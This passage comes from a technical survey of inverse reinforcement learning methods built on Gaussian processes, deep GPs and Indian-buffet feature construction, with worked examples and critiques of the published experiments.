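The integral covers every possible sequence b, and computing it normally requires planning over the whole state space. In *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, Levine and Koltun avoid this by replacing R with a quadratic function that matches it near the demonstration:

R(b) ≈ R(a) + gᵀ(b − a) + ½(b − a)ᵀH(b − a)

The gradient g contains the slopes of the total reward with respect to each action, and the Hessian H contains the second derivatives. The integral then has a closed form, and the log likelihood becomes

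log P(a) ≈ ½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log|−H| − (d/2) log 2π

where d is the number of action variables. This is a Laplace approximation, which treats the distribution around the demonstration as Gaussian. (The published formula omits the minus sign inside the determinant, but the derivation includes it.)

The first term is zero if the demonstration lies exactly on a peak of the total reward, and it falls as the slope increases. The second term favours sharp peaks. Suppose there is one action a with reward R(a) = −½c(a − m)², which peaks at m with sharpness c. If the demonstrator chooses a = 1, a peak at 1 with c = 4 has a log likelihood of −0.23. This falls to −2.23 if the peak moves to 0, and to −3.22 if the peak stays at 1 but flattens to c = 0.01. A constant reward has c = 0 and a log likelihood of minus infinity, so this likelihood rules it out.

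The approximation assumes only that small changes to the demonstrated actions would have made the result worse. Levine and Koltun give the example of a skilled driver who takes every turn perfectly but follows a poor route. A method that assumes global optimality has to find a reward that justifies the route, whereas theirs learns only from how the driver handled the car. But it ignores the route even when the driver chose it well. The method also requires deterministic dynamics and a fixed number of time steps.

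Each action affects all later states, so g and H depend on how the reward changes with the states and how the states change with the actions. Computing H⁻¹g directly takes time proportional to the cube of the path length. If the algorithm treats the dynamics as linear around the demonstration, the time is proportional to the path length. The project page for *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* corrects an indexing error in the paper's matrix linking states to actions, so the version on that page is the one to implement.

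### Slopes and curvatures from the Gaussian process

Levine and Koltun offer a linear reward and a Gaussian process reward. The second has the same form as in GPIRL, a weighted sum of smooth bumps centred on inducing points, so its derivatives are easy to calculate. For one feature x with relevance weight λ, the bump k centred on the inducing point xᵢ has

slope = −λ(x − xᵢ)k

curvature = (λ²(x − xᵢ)² − λ)k

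The algorithm adds these up with the weights K⁻¹u and uses the chain rule to convert them into derivatives with respect to the state. This step needs the first and second derivatives of every feature. Numerical estimates are good enough, but the method is poorly suited to features that jump, such as the yes/no thresholds in objectworld.

In this example, a Gaussian process has λ = 1 and learned rewards of +1 at x = 0 and −1 at x = 2. The demonstrator makes a single choice, which sets x directly. The table gives the approximate log likelihood of three possible choices.

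| Chosen x | Slope | Curvature | Log likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.31 | −1.63 | −0.71 |
| 0.5 | −1.07 | −1.23 | −1.28 |
| 2 | −0.31 | +1.63 | undefined |

The point x = 2 lies in a valley, where −H is negative, so its logarithm is undefined. Such cases don't arise under a good reward, but the optimiser needs a valid starting point. For the linear version, Levine and Koltun add an artificial feature that curves downwards everywhere. They double its weight until every demonstration lies on a peak, then gradually reduce the weight to zero.

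In their tests of the two versions, the true reward had a peak in the centre and four pits around it, plus a penalty for large actions. In a navigation task on a plane, the linear version used 25 Gaussian bumps on a grid as features, which can represent this reward well. Both versions converged to the correct policy, but the linear one needed fewer demonstrations because it only had to find the weights. On a two-link robot arm, with only the coordinates of the arm's tip as features, the Gaussian process version was the only method that learned the reward.

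Ordinary maximum-entropy IRL did not converge to the correct policy when the demonstrations were only locally optimal, no matter how many it received. It also had to divide states and actions into a grid, which became intractable for arms with more than two links. The local method's processing time rose much more slowly with the number of links, and the quality of its rewards hardly declined.

Levine and Koltun also trained the Gaussian process version on sixteen 13-second examples from human drivers in a simulator with continuous steering, throttle and brakes. The true rewards were unknown, so they compared the resulting driving with held-out demonstrations. The aggressive style matched well, with an average speed of 158.1 km/h against 158.2 for the human. The tailgating style was recognisable but less accurate, at 97.5 km/h against 115.3. Reproducing a driving style is weaker evidence for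 the learned reward than a low expected value difference would be.

### A Gaussian process over values

Planning is expensive because the algorithm must go from rewards to values. The opposite calculation is cheap. Li and Burdick (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces via Function Approximation*, therefore put the Gaussian process on the sum of a state's reward and its discounted future value:

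f(s) = r(s) + γV⋆(s)

They count a reward when the agent arrives in a state. If the agent instead receives the reward of its current state, as in the usual equations for GPIRL, f is simply the optimal value function. The Q-value of an action is the expected f at the next state, and the reward follows in one step:

r(s) = f(s) − γ max Σ T(s′|s, a) f(s′), with the maximum taken over actions a

In the three-cell corridor with γ = 0.9, for example, values of 8.1, 9 and 10 imply rewards of 8.1 − 0.9 × 9 = 0, 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 and 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1. Any f gives rewards and values that are consistent with each other, so the optimiser never has to solve a planning problem. The rest of the algorithm follows GPIRL. The values of f at the inducing points are unknowns, the mean of the Gaussian process gives f everywhere else, and the likelihood is the Boltzmann likelihood.

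Li and Burdick timed one optimisation step in objectworlds of different sizes and found that the Gaussian process method was much faster than maximum-entropy IRL in large ones. With 25 states, the Gaussian process method took 0.33 seconds and maximum-entropy IRL took 0.02. With 9,025 states, the Gaussian process method took 12 seconds and maximum-entropy IRL took almost six hours. The programs used different software, but that is unlikely to explain a difference of more than a thousandfold.

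However, moving the Gaussian process from rewards to values changes the prior, because a kernel on features then assumes that similar states have similar values. Two identical patches of road can have the same reward but very different values if only one leads to the goal. Values also depend on the transition probabilities, so f does not carry over to a new environment, although the extracted rewards might. Levine and Koltun object to an earlier method that learned value functions for a similar reason, which is that good features for values are hard to construct and do not transfer between domains.

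Li and Burdick tested the accuracy of the Gaussian process version only on a 5 × 5 grid with two objects. They used a neural network to represent f in larger problems, including a clinical study with 80,000 states that recorded how patients with spinal cord injuries shifted their weight. They left the Gaussian process out of that study because it depends on the choice of inducing points. Their results therefore show that the calculation is fast but provide little evidence of how good the Gaussian process prior is at that scale.

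### Preferences between actions

Qiao and Beling (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process*, avoid repeated planning by treating the demonstrated actions as optimal. They call their method GPIRL, as Levine and colleagues do theirs, but the two methods have different likelihoods and priors.

At each observed state they draw a preference graph with two layers. The actions that the demonstrator took go in the top layer and all other actions go in the bottom layer. An arrow from u to v means that the demonstrator prefers u to v, and a double arrow between two actions in the top layer means a tie. The two relations have the likelihoods

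P(u preferred to v) = Φ((Q(s, u) − Q(s, v)) / √2σ)

P(u tied with v) ∝ exp(−½(Q(s, u) − Q(s, v))²)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the amount of noise in the demonstrator's judgement. With σ = 1, the probability of preferring an action is 0.76 if its Q-value is higher by 1, and 0.92 if it is higher by 2. If two actions are tied, the same differences multiply the likelihood by 0.61 and 0.14. The graph records which actions the demonstrator took but not how often, so a single slip is tied with a good action chosen many times.

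Each action has its own reward function with an independent Gaussian process prior. The kernel has one length-scale for all features, so it cannot suppress irrelevant features individually as the relevance weights in GPIRL can. The MAP estimate minimises

½ Σ rₐᵀKₐ⁻¹rₐ + ½ Σ (Q(s, u) − Q(s, v))² − Σ log Φ(z)

where the first sum covers the actions, the second covers the ties and the third covers the strict preferences, with z standing for the fraction inside Φ above. If the policy is known, its Q-values are linear in the rewards, and one matrix inversion gives all of them. This makes the objective convex for fixed hyperparameters. Newton's method can then find the best rewards without the random restarts that GPIRL needs, although learning the hyperparameters is still a separate problem.

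Qiao and Beling also describe a simpler version for a demonstrator whose optimal action is known in every state. It places an ordinary Gaussian prior on the rewards and finds the most probable rewards that make all those actions optimal by solving a convex quadratic programme. If the prior mean is zero, halving any valid set of rewards gives another valid set with a higher prior probability, so the rewards shrink towards zero unless other constraints stop them.

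Qiao and Beling compared their algorithms only with Ng and Russell's linear method. In gridworlds with a complete policy, all three algorithms found rewards that reproduced it. On a 30 × 30 grid, an ordinary reinforcement learner took 35 seconds to find the best policy with the Gaussian-process rewards and 75 seconds with the linear method's. Qiao and Beling suggest that their rewards give the learner more feedback along the way. For incomplete demonstrations, they tested the rewards on 1,000 new gridworld problems and counted how often the learner reached the demonstrator's goal. The Gaussian process did better than the linear method, especially with few observations, but this score doesn't measure how efficient the route was.

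In another test, a weak car had to rock back and forth to escape a valley. The method was given actions in half of the states and predicted the rewards in the others, and the resulting policy performed about as well as the demonstrator's. None of these tests compares preference graphs with the GPIRL of Levine and colleagues, so they do not show which likelihood is better. Nearly a decade later, Qiao and Lin (2021) returned to combining preference graphs with Gaussian processes in *Gaussian processes non‐linear inverse reinforcement learning*.

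### Demonstrations of what not to do

A good driver rarely heads for the side of the road, so good demonstrations contain little information about how bad such states are. Lee, Choi and Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Leveraged Gaussian Processes* (2016), add negative demonstrations to GPIRL. Every demonstrator has a proficiency l between −1 and +1. An expert has +1, while a demonstrator with −1 pursues the opposite of the expert's reward. The kernel becomes

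k(x, l; x′, l′) = cos(π|l − l′|/2) × (squared exponential kernel of x and x′)

For two demonstrators with the same proficiency, the cosine is 1 and the kernel is unchanged. For proficiencies of +1 and −1, the cosine is −1, so a high reward for one is an equally low reward for the other. If the inducing points hold the expert's rewards, a demonstrator with proficiency 0.5 has those rewards multiplied by 0.71. Under the maximum-entropy model, smaller rewards make behaviour less predictable, so this demonstrator is a noisier version of the expert. At proficiency 0, all the rewards are zero and the demonstrations carry no information.

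In the corridor, a negative example can help us tell whether the rewards at L, M and R are 0, 0, 1 or −1, 0, 1. An expert's move right from M provides little evidence, because its probability is 0.63 under the first set of rewards and 0.68 under the second (using the Boltzmann model with η = 1). A negative demonstrator's move left from M has a probability of 0.42 under the first set and 0.68 under the second, so observing it lowers the inferred reward at L, where the expert never went.

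Lee and colleagues tested the method on a 32 × 32 objectworld with two colours and averaged the results over eight runs. The table gives the expected value difference for GPIRL, which received only positive demonstrations, and for their method, which received the same total number, of which 10%, 30% or 50% were negative.

| Demonstrations | GPIRL | 10% negative | 30% negative | 50% negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
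| 10 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| 40 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| 80 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| 160 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| 320 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 640 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

A modest share of negative demonstrations usually helped when there were few demonstrations. The equal mix did worse than GPIRL at four of the seven sizes, and its score varied erratically, which suggests a lot of noise with only eight runs. All these differences are small compared with the gap to the other methods in the test, which scored above 9.

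The simulated negative demonstrators optimised exactly the inverted reward that the model assumes, but real bad examples are rarely so consistent. A learner driver who crashes, for example, was probably trying not to and may have driven well until then. Lee and colleagues recognise that failed demonstrations can contain good behaviour, and distinguish them from true examples of what not to do. The model also needs someone to supply the proficiency. Lin and Shin (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, use rankings of imperfect demonstrations instead, and model the uncertainty in the learned rewards.

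A less drastic option is to give doubtful demonstrations less weight. Batzianoulis, Iwane and colleagues (2021), in *Customizing skills for assistive robotic manipulators*, did this with a real robot arm that moved past a wine glass while a volunteer watched. A cap of electrodes recorded the brain response that occurs when a person expects an error, and a decoder estimated its probability. The reward learning weighted each of the robot's paths by one minus this probability. The reward was a sum of Gaussian kernels centred on the obstacle, an approach the paper derives from GPIRL.

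Three demonstrations were enough to find a path that suited the person. In the first experiment, eight volunteers corrected 60 of 224 movements before the robot adapted and 9 of 336 afterwards. In a harder experiment, five volunteers had the robot pick up and place objects, and corrections fell from 41 of 192 movements to 24 of 320. Corrections fell even though the decoder classified only about 70% of the robot's paths correctly during continuous movement.

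These are useful results from very little data, but the learning problem was small. The kernels already centred the reward on the obstacle, so the algorithm mainly had to learn how much distance each person wanted. The paths before adaptation also came from random settings, which makes them an easy baseline. All thirteen volunteers were able-bodied, though the researchers intend the system for people with severe motor impairments.

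### Gaussian processes that model the loss

BO-IRL, introduced by Balakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) in *Efficient Exploration of Reward Functions in Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bayesian Optimization*, uses a Gaussian process to search for reward parameters rather than as a prior on rewards. It assumes the reward has a fixed form with a few unknown parameters θ. In the paper's gridworld, for example, the reward is an S-shaped function of the number of coins in a cell, with three parameters. Testing one setting of θ means finding the optimal policy for that reward and then calculating the negative log likelihood of the demonstrations. BO-IRL fits the Gaussian process to the values calculated so far and uses it to choose the next setting to test.

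The Gaussian process in BO-IRL maps the parameters θ of a whole reward function to a loss that measures how badly that reward explains the demonstrations, whereas the one in GPIRL maps a state's features to its reward. The uncertainty in BO-IRL is about the loss, and it would disappear if every value of θ were tested, even if the only data were one short demonstration that many rewards explain equally well. The designer also fixes the form of the reward in BO-IRL, so its complexity does not grow with the data.

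A squared exponential kernel works poorly here because two distant values of θ can give rewards that lead to the same behaviour. Balakrishnan and colleagues therefore compare rewards by how strongly they favour the demonstrated paths over random paths with the same start and length. With this kernel, BO-IRL matched the expert's score in the gridworld after 16 iterations on average, against about 630 for Bayesian IRL with random sampling. However, BO-IRL succeeded in 70% of runs, compared with 80% for Bayesian IRL.

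One of their experiments also shows the risk of relying on the likelihood alone. A robot gripper had to reach a target, and the unknown parameters included how close it had to get to succeed. The search gradually found rewards that fit the demonstrations better but had a much larger success area, and the gripper reached the target less often. A prior that favoured small target areas might have prevented this.

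### Q-values and learned features in recent work

QVIRL (Bajgar and colleagues, 2026) applies Gaussian processes to much larger problems by placing them on optimal Q-values. A neural network converts each state and action into a mean, a standard deviation and learned features. A squared exponential kernel on those features determines the correlation between any two Q-values. Zhou and colleagues point out that Gaussian process regression needs large samples when the inputs have many dimensions, and this approach helps with that weakness.

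Like Li and Burdick, Bajgar and colleagues obtain rewards from values without planning, but they keep the prior on the rewards. The value of a state is the maximum of several uncertain Q-values. This maximum is not normally distributed, so they approximate it with a normal distribution, combining the actions two at a time. The rewards are then also normally distributed, and a penalty keeps their distribution close to the prior.

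Bajgar and colleagues tested the uncertainty estimates on 100 random 8 × 8 gridworlds, with five demonstrations of five steps each. They replaced the Gaussian process with an ordinary multivariate normal distribution in these small worlds. QVIRL's 90% intervals contained the true reward in 90% of states, compared with 52% for AVRIL, an earlier approximate method. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the optimal policy 100, QVIRL's policy scored 71 and a policy based on slow, accurate sampling scored 75. The gap widened to 50 against 62 when the aim was to do well under the worst 10% of plausible rewards, so the approximation is less reliable for extreme cases.

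The largest tests used screen images from two Atari games, with 20 demonstrations per game. QVIRL scored 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders, while IQ-Learn, a strong imitation method that doesn't estimate uncertainty, scored 20.0 and 740. The differences are within the margin of error. The accuracy of the intervals is harder to judge at this scale, because the sampling method used as the reference in the gridworlds is too slow for Atari.

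## Stacked Gaussian processes that learn their own features

A Gaussian process on raw features applies what it learns about one state to others with similar features. This often gives the wrong answer in binary world, where the reward depends on how many of nine neighbouring cells are blue. Jin and colleagues' method, deep Gaussian process IRL (DGP-IRL), adds another Gaussian process beneath the reward to turn the raw features into new ones before the model compares states. The first version of their paper, from December 2015, tested the method on objectworld and binary world, and the published 2017 version added highway driving.

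### Why distance misleads in binary world

Nine digits can represent each neighbourhood, with 1 for blue and 0 for red. The neighbourhoods 111100000 and 000001111 have the same reward, while 111110000 has the opposite one. Yet a squared exponential kernel with its variance and all its relevance weights set to 1 correlates 111100000 much more strongly with 111110000 than with 000001111.

The problem affects every pattern with four blue cells. The table sorts other patterns by how many cells separate them from such a pattern.

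| Cells that differ | Number of patterns | With reward +1 | With reward −1 | Kernel correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 36 | 20 | 0 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 84 | 0 | 40 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 126 | 60 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 126 | 0 | 60 | 0.08 |

Changing an odd number of cells always turns an even count of blue cells into an odd one, so the typical reward switches sign with each additional change. A kernel that falls steadily with distance cannot represent this alternation. Given the exact rewards of all nine patterns that differ from a target pattern in one cell, the model predicts a reward of −0.77 for the target, whose true reward is +1.

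Relevance weights do not solve the problem, because all nine cells matter equally. Raising every weight to 10 cuts the correlation between the closest patterns to 0.007. The model then stops making confident mistakes, but it predicts almost zero for any pattern it was not trained on, so it has to learn the reward of each of the 512 patterns separately.

### From raw features to a latent layer

DGP-IRL has two layers of Gaussian processes. In the notation of Jin and colleagues, X holds the raw features of all states and D is a layer of learned features, so the demonstrations need another letter, M. The model generates behaviour in four steps:

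1. A separate Gaussian process for each learned feature maps X to a latent layer B. "Latent" means that nobody observes these values.
2. Independent noise with variance 1/τ turns B into a noisy copy, D.
3. Another Gaussian process maps D to the rewards r.
4. The maximum-entropy model turns the rewards into the demonstrated actions M.

Both layers use inducing points. In the first, V holds the latent values at a set of points W in the raw feature space. In the second, f holds the rewards at a set of points Z in the latent space, and has the same job as u in GPIRL. Given V, each column b of the latent layer has a normal distribution with

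mean = K(X,W) K(W,W)⁻¹ v

covariance Σ = K(X,X) − K(X,W) K(W,W)⁻¹ K(W,X)

where v is the matching column of V. The second layer keeps only the mean, as GPIRL does:

r = K(D,Z) K(Z,Z)⁻¹ f

In binary world, a good latent feature would be the number of blue cells. All 126 patterns with four blue cells would then share one point in the latent space, so learning the reward of one would determine the reward of the rest. Patterns with four and five blue cells would be one unit apart. With a relevance weight of 4 in the second layer, their rewards would have a correlation of 0.14, which is low enough to allow opposite rewards. The reward layer would need to map only ten counts, from zero to nine, to rewards.

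The first layer can easily represent such a count, since it is the sum of the nine digits. A squared exponential kernel with small relevance weights favours functions that are close to linear over the range of the data. Each layer therefore has a fairly smooth function to learn, although the two together produce a reward that jumps between neighbouring patterns. The model has to learn a useful feature from the demonstrated actions alone, and features other than the number of blue cells may also explain those actions.

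### Why the usual inference fails

In an ordinary deep Gaussian process, the final outputs are measurements, such as temperatures, with normally distributed noise. The latent layers are unknown, so they are usually inferred by variational inference, which approximates their distribution with a normal one and maximises a lower bound on the marginal likelihood, the probability of the measurements averaged over all possible values of the latent layers. This averaging protects against overfitting, because a latent layer that explains the data only if its values are exactly right contributes little to the average.

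The calculation works because the log of a normal density is quadratic in the outputs, so its average depends only on averages of kernel values and of their products. These averages have closed forms for the squared exponential kernel.

IRL has no measured outputs, and the soft values in its log likelihood come from solving a planning problem. These values are not quadratic in the rewards, and their average over an uncertain D has no closed form.

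Dilkas shows that averaging is difficult even with a single layer. The variational objective splits the log likelihood into a part that is linear in the rewards, which is easy to average, and a part made of soft values, which is not. Most of the theory in the work proves that the second part can be differentiated inside the integral. Estimating that integral by sampling requires solving a planning problem for every sampled reward.

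### The objective, term by term

Jin and colleagues avoid the average by shrinking two of the distributions to single points. Their approximation has the form

q(f) q(D) p(B|V, X) q(V)

Both q(f) and q(D) are delta distributions, which put all their probability on one value. The point for f is a free parameter. The point for each column of D is K(X,W) K(W,W)⁻¹ v, the mean of the matching column of B, with v now standing for the mean of that column of V under q(V). The distribution q(V) stays normal, with a covariance matrix G for each latent feature. With n states and m latent features, the objective becomes

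L(fit) + L(reward) − L(KL) + L(latent) − (nm/2) log(2π/τ)

The first term, L(fit), is the log likelihood of the demonstrations under the rewards computed from the two points. Computing it requires solving one planning problem per optimisation step, as in GPIRL.

L(reward) is the log prior density of the rewards at the second layer's inducing points:

L(reward) = log N(f; 0, K(Z,Z))

GPIRL has the same term with u in place of f. Here too, the objective can go to infinity when inducing points coincide, so an implementation needs a safeguard against this.

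L(KL) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior on V to q(V), a measure of how far the learned distribution has moved from the prior. For a single inducing point with a prior variance of 1 it is

½(G + v² − 1 − log G)

The penalty is zero when the prior is left unchanged (v = 0 and G = 1). Moving v alone to 2 raises the penalty to 2, and cutting the variance G alone to 0.01 raises it to 1.8. The penalty is therefore higher when latent features vary strongly or are estimated with little uncertainty.

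L(latent) penalises whatever variance remains in the latent layer:

L(latent) = −(τ/2) Σ tr(Σ + AGAᵀ), summed over the latent features, with A = K(X,W) K(W,W)⁻¹

The trace adds up the variance of one latent feature over all the states. The first part, Σ, is large for states far from every inducing point in W, and the second reflects uncertainty about V. The trace term comes from the noise that separates B from D. Since D equals the mean of B, the expected squared difference between them is the variance of B. A large τ means little noise and a heavy penalty, but the last term of the objective favors a large τ.

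The resulting objective omits the entropies of q(f) and q(D), which are minus infinity because both are delta distributions, so it is not strictly a lower bound on the marginal likelihood. Omitting this infinite constant does not change which settings are best, but it makes the method closer to a MAP estimate of f and D with a variational penalty on the first layer.

### What stays uncertain

| Quantity | What it holds | Treatment |
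|---|---|---|
| V | latent values at the inducing points W | normal distribution |
| B | latent features of the states | normal distribution given V |
| D | noisy copy of B | single point |
| f | rewards at the inducing points Z | single point |
| r | rewards of the states | single point, computed from D and f |

The predicted rewards do not reflect the uncertainty in V and B. For a state with features x in a new environment, the method first computes the latent position d = K(x,W) K(W,W)⁻¹ v and then the reward K(d,Z) K(Z,Z)⁻¹ f. Both steps use point estimates, so the user gets one number for each state and no indication of how reliable it is.

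Even the distribution that survives carries little information about the demonstrator. The covariance G appears in L(KL) and L(latent) but not in the fit to the demonstrations. Setting the derivative of the objective with respect to G to zero gives

G = (K(W,W)⁻¹ + τAᵀA)⁻¹

G depends on the features of the states, the inducing points and the kernel settings. With one inducing point of prior variance 1, ten states that share its features, and τ = 1, G is 1/11, or about 0.09, whether the learner has one demonstration or a thousand. More demonstrations can change G only by changing the fitted kernel settings or the noise level.

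According to the first version of the paper, the variational treatment guards against overfitting through an automatic form of Occam's razor. This is plausible for the map from raw features to latent ones, where the KL term penalizes complex functions. The argument does not extend to f, which has a prior but is not averaged over, just like the inducing rewards in GPIRL. The method therefore offers a more flexible reward prior than GPIRL but still lacks a reward posterior.

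### Tests in training and in new worlds

Jin and colleagues compared DGP-IRL with GPIRL and several methods that use linear rewards. On objectworld, DGP-IRL outperformed them in the training world, and the rewards it learned also transferred to new worlds. Objectworld is a weak test of whether a learned layer helps, because states with similar distances to objects already have similar rewards, and GPIRL does well without such a layer.

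The two methods differ more clearly in Binary world, mainly in transfer. Both did well in the training world, but GPIRL fell behind in new worlds while DGP-IRL continued to do well. DGP-IRL also reproduced the true rewards more closely in the reward maps from 128 demonstrations.

A method can do well in the training world by memorising patterns. The public DGP-IRL code, *dgp irl*, runs on top of the MATLAB toolbox by Levine and colleagues, and its example uses a 12 × 12 binary world with eight demonstrations of 144 steps. A world of that size contains only about a quarter of the 512 possible patterns. A kernel that treats every pattern separately could fit all of those and still provide no information about roughly three quarters of the cells in a new world. Wulfmeier and colleagues saw GPIRL behave much like this in their own tests with 128 demonstrations. It recovered the correct reward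 for some of the training patterns, but its rewards for unseen patterns were inaccurate and the whole map was too smooth.

The transfer result is good evidence that the latent layer learned something general about the patterns. However, the test suits the model because a single intermediate quantity, the count, explains the whole reward. If the reward were built from many unrelated exceptions, the first layer would have much less structure to learn.

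On the highway, Jin and colleagues measured the expected value difference in training and how often the learned policy drove too fast. DGP-IRL again outperformed its rivals, but the experiment did not test transfer. This omission is significant because in the original GPIRL experiments with yes/no features, the methods differed only slightly on the training highway but greatly on new highways.

None of the methods compared with DGP-IRL used a neural network for the reward, although Wulfmeier and colleagues had already shown that a network could learn binary world. The experiments therefore support learning features over using a fixed kernel on raw ones, but they do not show whether Gaussian processes learn features better than a neural network would. The claim that DGP-IRL needs few demonstrations likewise holds only in comparison with GPIRL and the linear methods.

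### Cost and later use

For n states and K inducing points, the Gaussian process calculations take time proportional to nK². With 1,024 states and 100 inducing points, this is about 10 million operations, up to a constant factor. DGP-IRL must also solve the planning problem, so it is no easier than GPIRL to apply to a large state space.

The second layer may still save computation when the reward is complicated. Wulfmeier and colleagues object that GPIRL needs more inducing points as the reward becomes more complex, until it becomes impractical. In binary world, a single-layer model may need a point for almost every pattern, whereas a reward layer that works on the count needs ten at most. However, the two-layer model is harder to optimise, because the learned features, the rewards and the kernels of both layers all have to fit one another.

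Few later studies have used DGP-IRL, and independent replications are hard to find. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Deep Gaussian Processes* (2020) applies deep Gaussian processes to the related problem of predicting how the environment will respond to an action. It aims to capture abrupt or changing dynamics while tracking uncertainty, which can grow very quickly over a few predicted steps. This problem is easier than inverse reinforcement learning in one respect, because the learner observes the next state directly and can fit the model to it.

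Bajgar and colleagues describe a 2021 method as the only earlier use of variational inference in Bayesian IRL, and do not cite DGP-IRL. The omission is understandable if the aim is a posterior over rewards, which DGP-IRL does not provide. Like DGP-IRL, their method, QVIRL, passes learned features to a kernel, but it carries its uncertainty through to the rewards.

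## Building reward features from logical combinations

DGP-IRL and QVIRL learn features that are unnamed coordinates, so a designer cannot easily tell from them what the demonstrator cares about. Another family of methods starts from yes/no statements that a designer supplies, such as "a police car is within two car-lengths", and looks for combinations that explain the behaviour. The result is a list of conditions, each with a weight.

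Choi and Kim (2013), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the statements the designer supplies atomic features and their combinations composite features. A composite feature is a logical conjunction, which is true in a state only if all its conditions hold. Conditions can be negated, as in "no police car is within two car-lengths". The reward is a weighted sum of composite features, so it can include a bonus for "A and B" even if the designer supplied A and B only as separate features.

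### FIRL: regrouping states around a reward

The year before GPIRL appeared, Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010), in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced FIRL, which builds such conjunctions by repeating two steps:

1. Find a reward for every state that makes the demonstrated actions optimal and is as close as possible to constant within each current group of states.
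2. Regroup the states with a regression tree, which splits them by one atomic feature at a time so that the rewards within each group are as similar as possible.

Each path from the top of the tree to a final group is a conjunction. Suppose the demonstrator heads for states that have both A and B. The first step gives high rewards to the few such states on the demonstrated paths. The tree may then split the states by A, and those with A by B, which produces three groups: "A and B", "A and not B" and "not A". In the next round, the first step pushes all the states in "A and B" toward the same reward, which spreads the high reward to states the demonstrator never visited. Levine and colleagues point out that the reward also transfers to any new environment where the atomic features are defined.

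Levine and colleagues tested FIRL on a simulated highway. One demonstrator, labelled "lawful", drove fast but avoided speeding in the right lane. The comparison included MMPBoost, which builds extra features by training classifiers to distinguish the demonstrated path from the path that scores best under its current reward. The table gives results for the lawful demonstrator, where feature distance is how far a policy's average features lie from the demonstrator's.

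| Method | Actions mispredicted | Feature distance | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 0% | 0 | 2.41 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.31 |
| MMPBoost, started from a speed feature | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.41 |
| MMPBoost | 27.2% | 0.113 | 1.07 |
| Random policy | 42.7% | 0.220 | 1.05 |

With the standard version of MMPBoost, the car slowed to the lowest speed after a short distance. Levine and colleagues attribute this to the many irrelevant features, which MMPBoost cannot filter out. When MMPBoost started from a single feature known to matter, the car's average speed matched the demonstrator's exactly, but it still sped in the right lane at times. Average speed and the share of mispredicted actions are therefore poor measures of whether a method has found the rule.

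FIRL's main weakness is its assumption that the demonstrator never makes a mistake. In the three-cell corridor, suppose a person at M moves right nine times and slips to the left once. Taken literally, the assumption requires both moves to be optimal, so L must be worth as much as R. A Boltzmann demonstrator with η = 1 and rewards 0, 0, 1 would move left 11% of the time, so one slip in ten moves is close to what that model predicts. In the GPIRL experiments, FIRL's assumption led it to learn an overly complicated reward from imperfect demonstrations.

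### The Indian buffet process

Choi and Kim's method, BNP-FIRL, keeps the conjunctions but replaces FIRL's hard constraint with the Boltzmann likelihood. It also puts a prior on the list of composite features. Because the number of these features is not known in advance, the prior is the Indian buffet process (IBP), a distribution over binary tables with an unlimited number of columns.

Customers enter a buffet with infinitely many dishes, one after another. The first takes a random number of dishes, drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean α. Customer i then does two things:

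- takes each dish that m earlier customers have taken with probability m/i
- takes a number of new dishes drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean α/i

The matrix has a row for each customer and a column for each dish, with a 1 wherever the customer took the dish. A customer can take several dishes or none, unlike in the Chinese restaurant process, where every customer sits at exactly one table.

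Suppose α = 1 and the first customer takes two dishes. The second customer takes each dish with probability 1/2 and has a 61% chance of taking no new ones. If the second takes only dish 1, the third customer takes dish 1 with probability 2/3 and dish 2 with probability 1/3, and adds 1/3 of a new dish on average. The expected number of dishes after M customers is α(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M), which is 1.8 for three customers and 5.4 for 128. As with the restaurant process, the order of arrival does not affect the probability of the final table.

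In BNP-FIRL, the customers are atomic features and the dishes are composite features, each of which is a conjunction. An atomic feature that takes a dish becomes one of the conditions in that conjunction.

### Three binary objects

BNP-FIRL describes the whole list of composite features with three binary objects. With M atomic and K composite features, they are:

- x, a vector of length M, which records whether each atomic feature takes part at all
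- Z, an M × K table drawn from the IBP, which records which composite features each atomic feature joins
- U, another M × K table, which holds 1 where the atomic feature appears as it is and 0 where it is negated

An atomic feature is a condition in composite feature k only if both its entry in x and its entry in column k of Z are 1. The table shows an example with three atomic features.

| Atomic feature | x | Z, column 1 | U, column 1 | Z, column 2 | U, column 2 |
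|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fast | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| police near | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| right lane | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first composite feature is "fast and police near", and the second "fast and not police near". Column 1 of Z includes the right lane, but this has no effect because the right lane's entry in x is 0. With weights of −2 and 1, the reward is −2 for driving fast near the police, 1 for driving fast elsewhere and 0 for driving slowly.

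The vector x is needed because the IBP alone favours very long conjunctions, even though Z could exclude an atomic feature by leaving its row empty. Each atomic feature joins α composite features on average, so with α = 1 and 128 atomic features, about 128 memberships are spread over 5.4 composite features, or roughly 24 conditions each. A conjunction of 24 conditions, half of them negated at random, would almost never be true. Choi and Kim therefore use a prior that favours a sparse x. Each entry of x is 1 with an unknown probability κ, which has a Beta(β₁, β₂) prior. The entries of U are fair coin flips, and the weights w have independent priors.

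If Φ stands for the resulting table of composite features in each state, the reward is r = Φw and the posterior is

P(Φ, w|D) ∝ P(D|Φ, w, η) P(w) P(x) P(Z) P(U)

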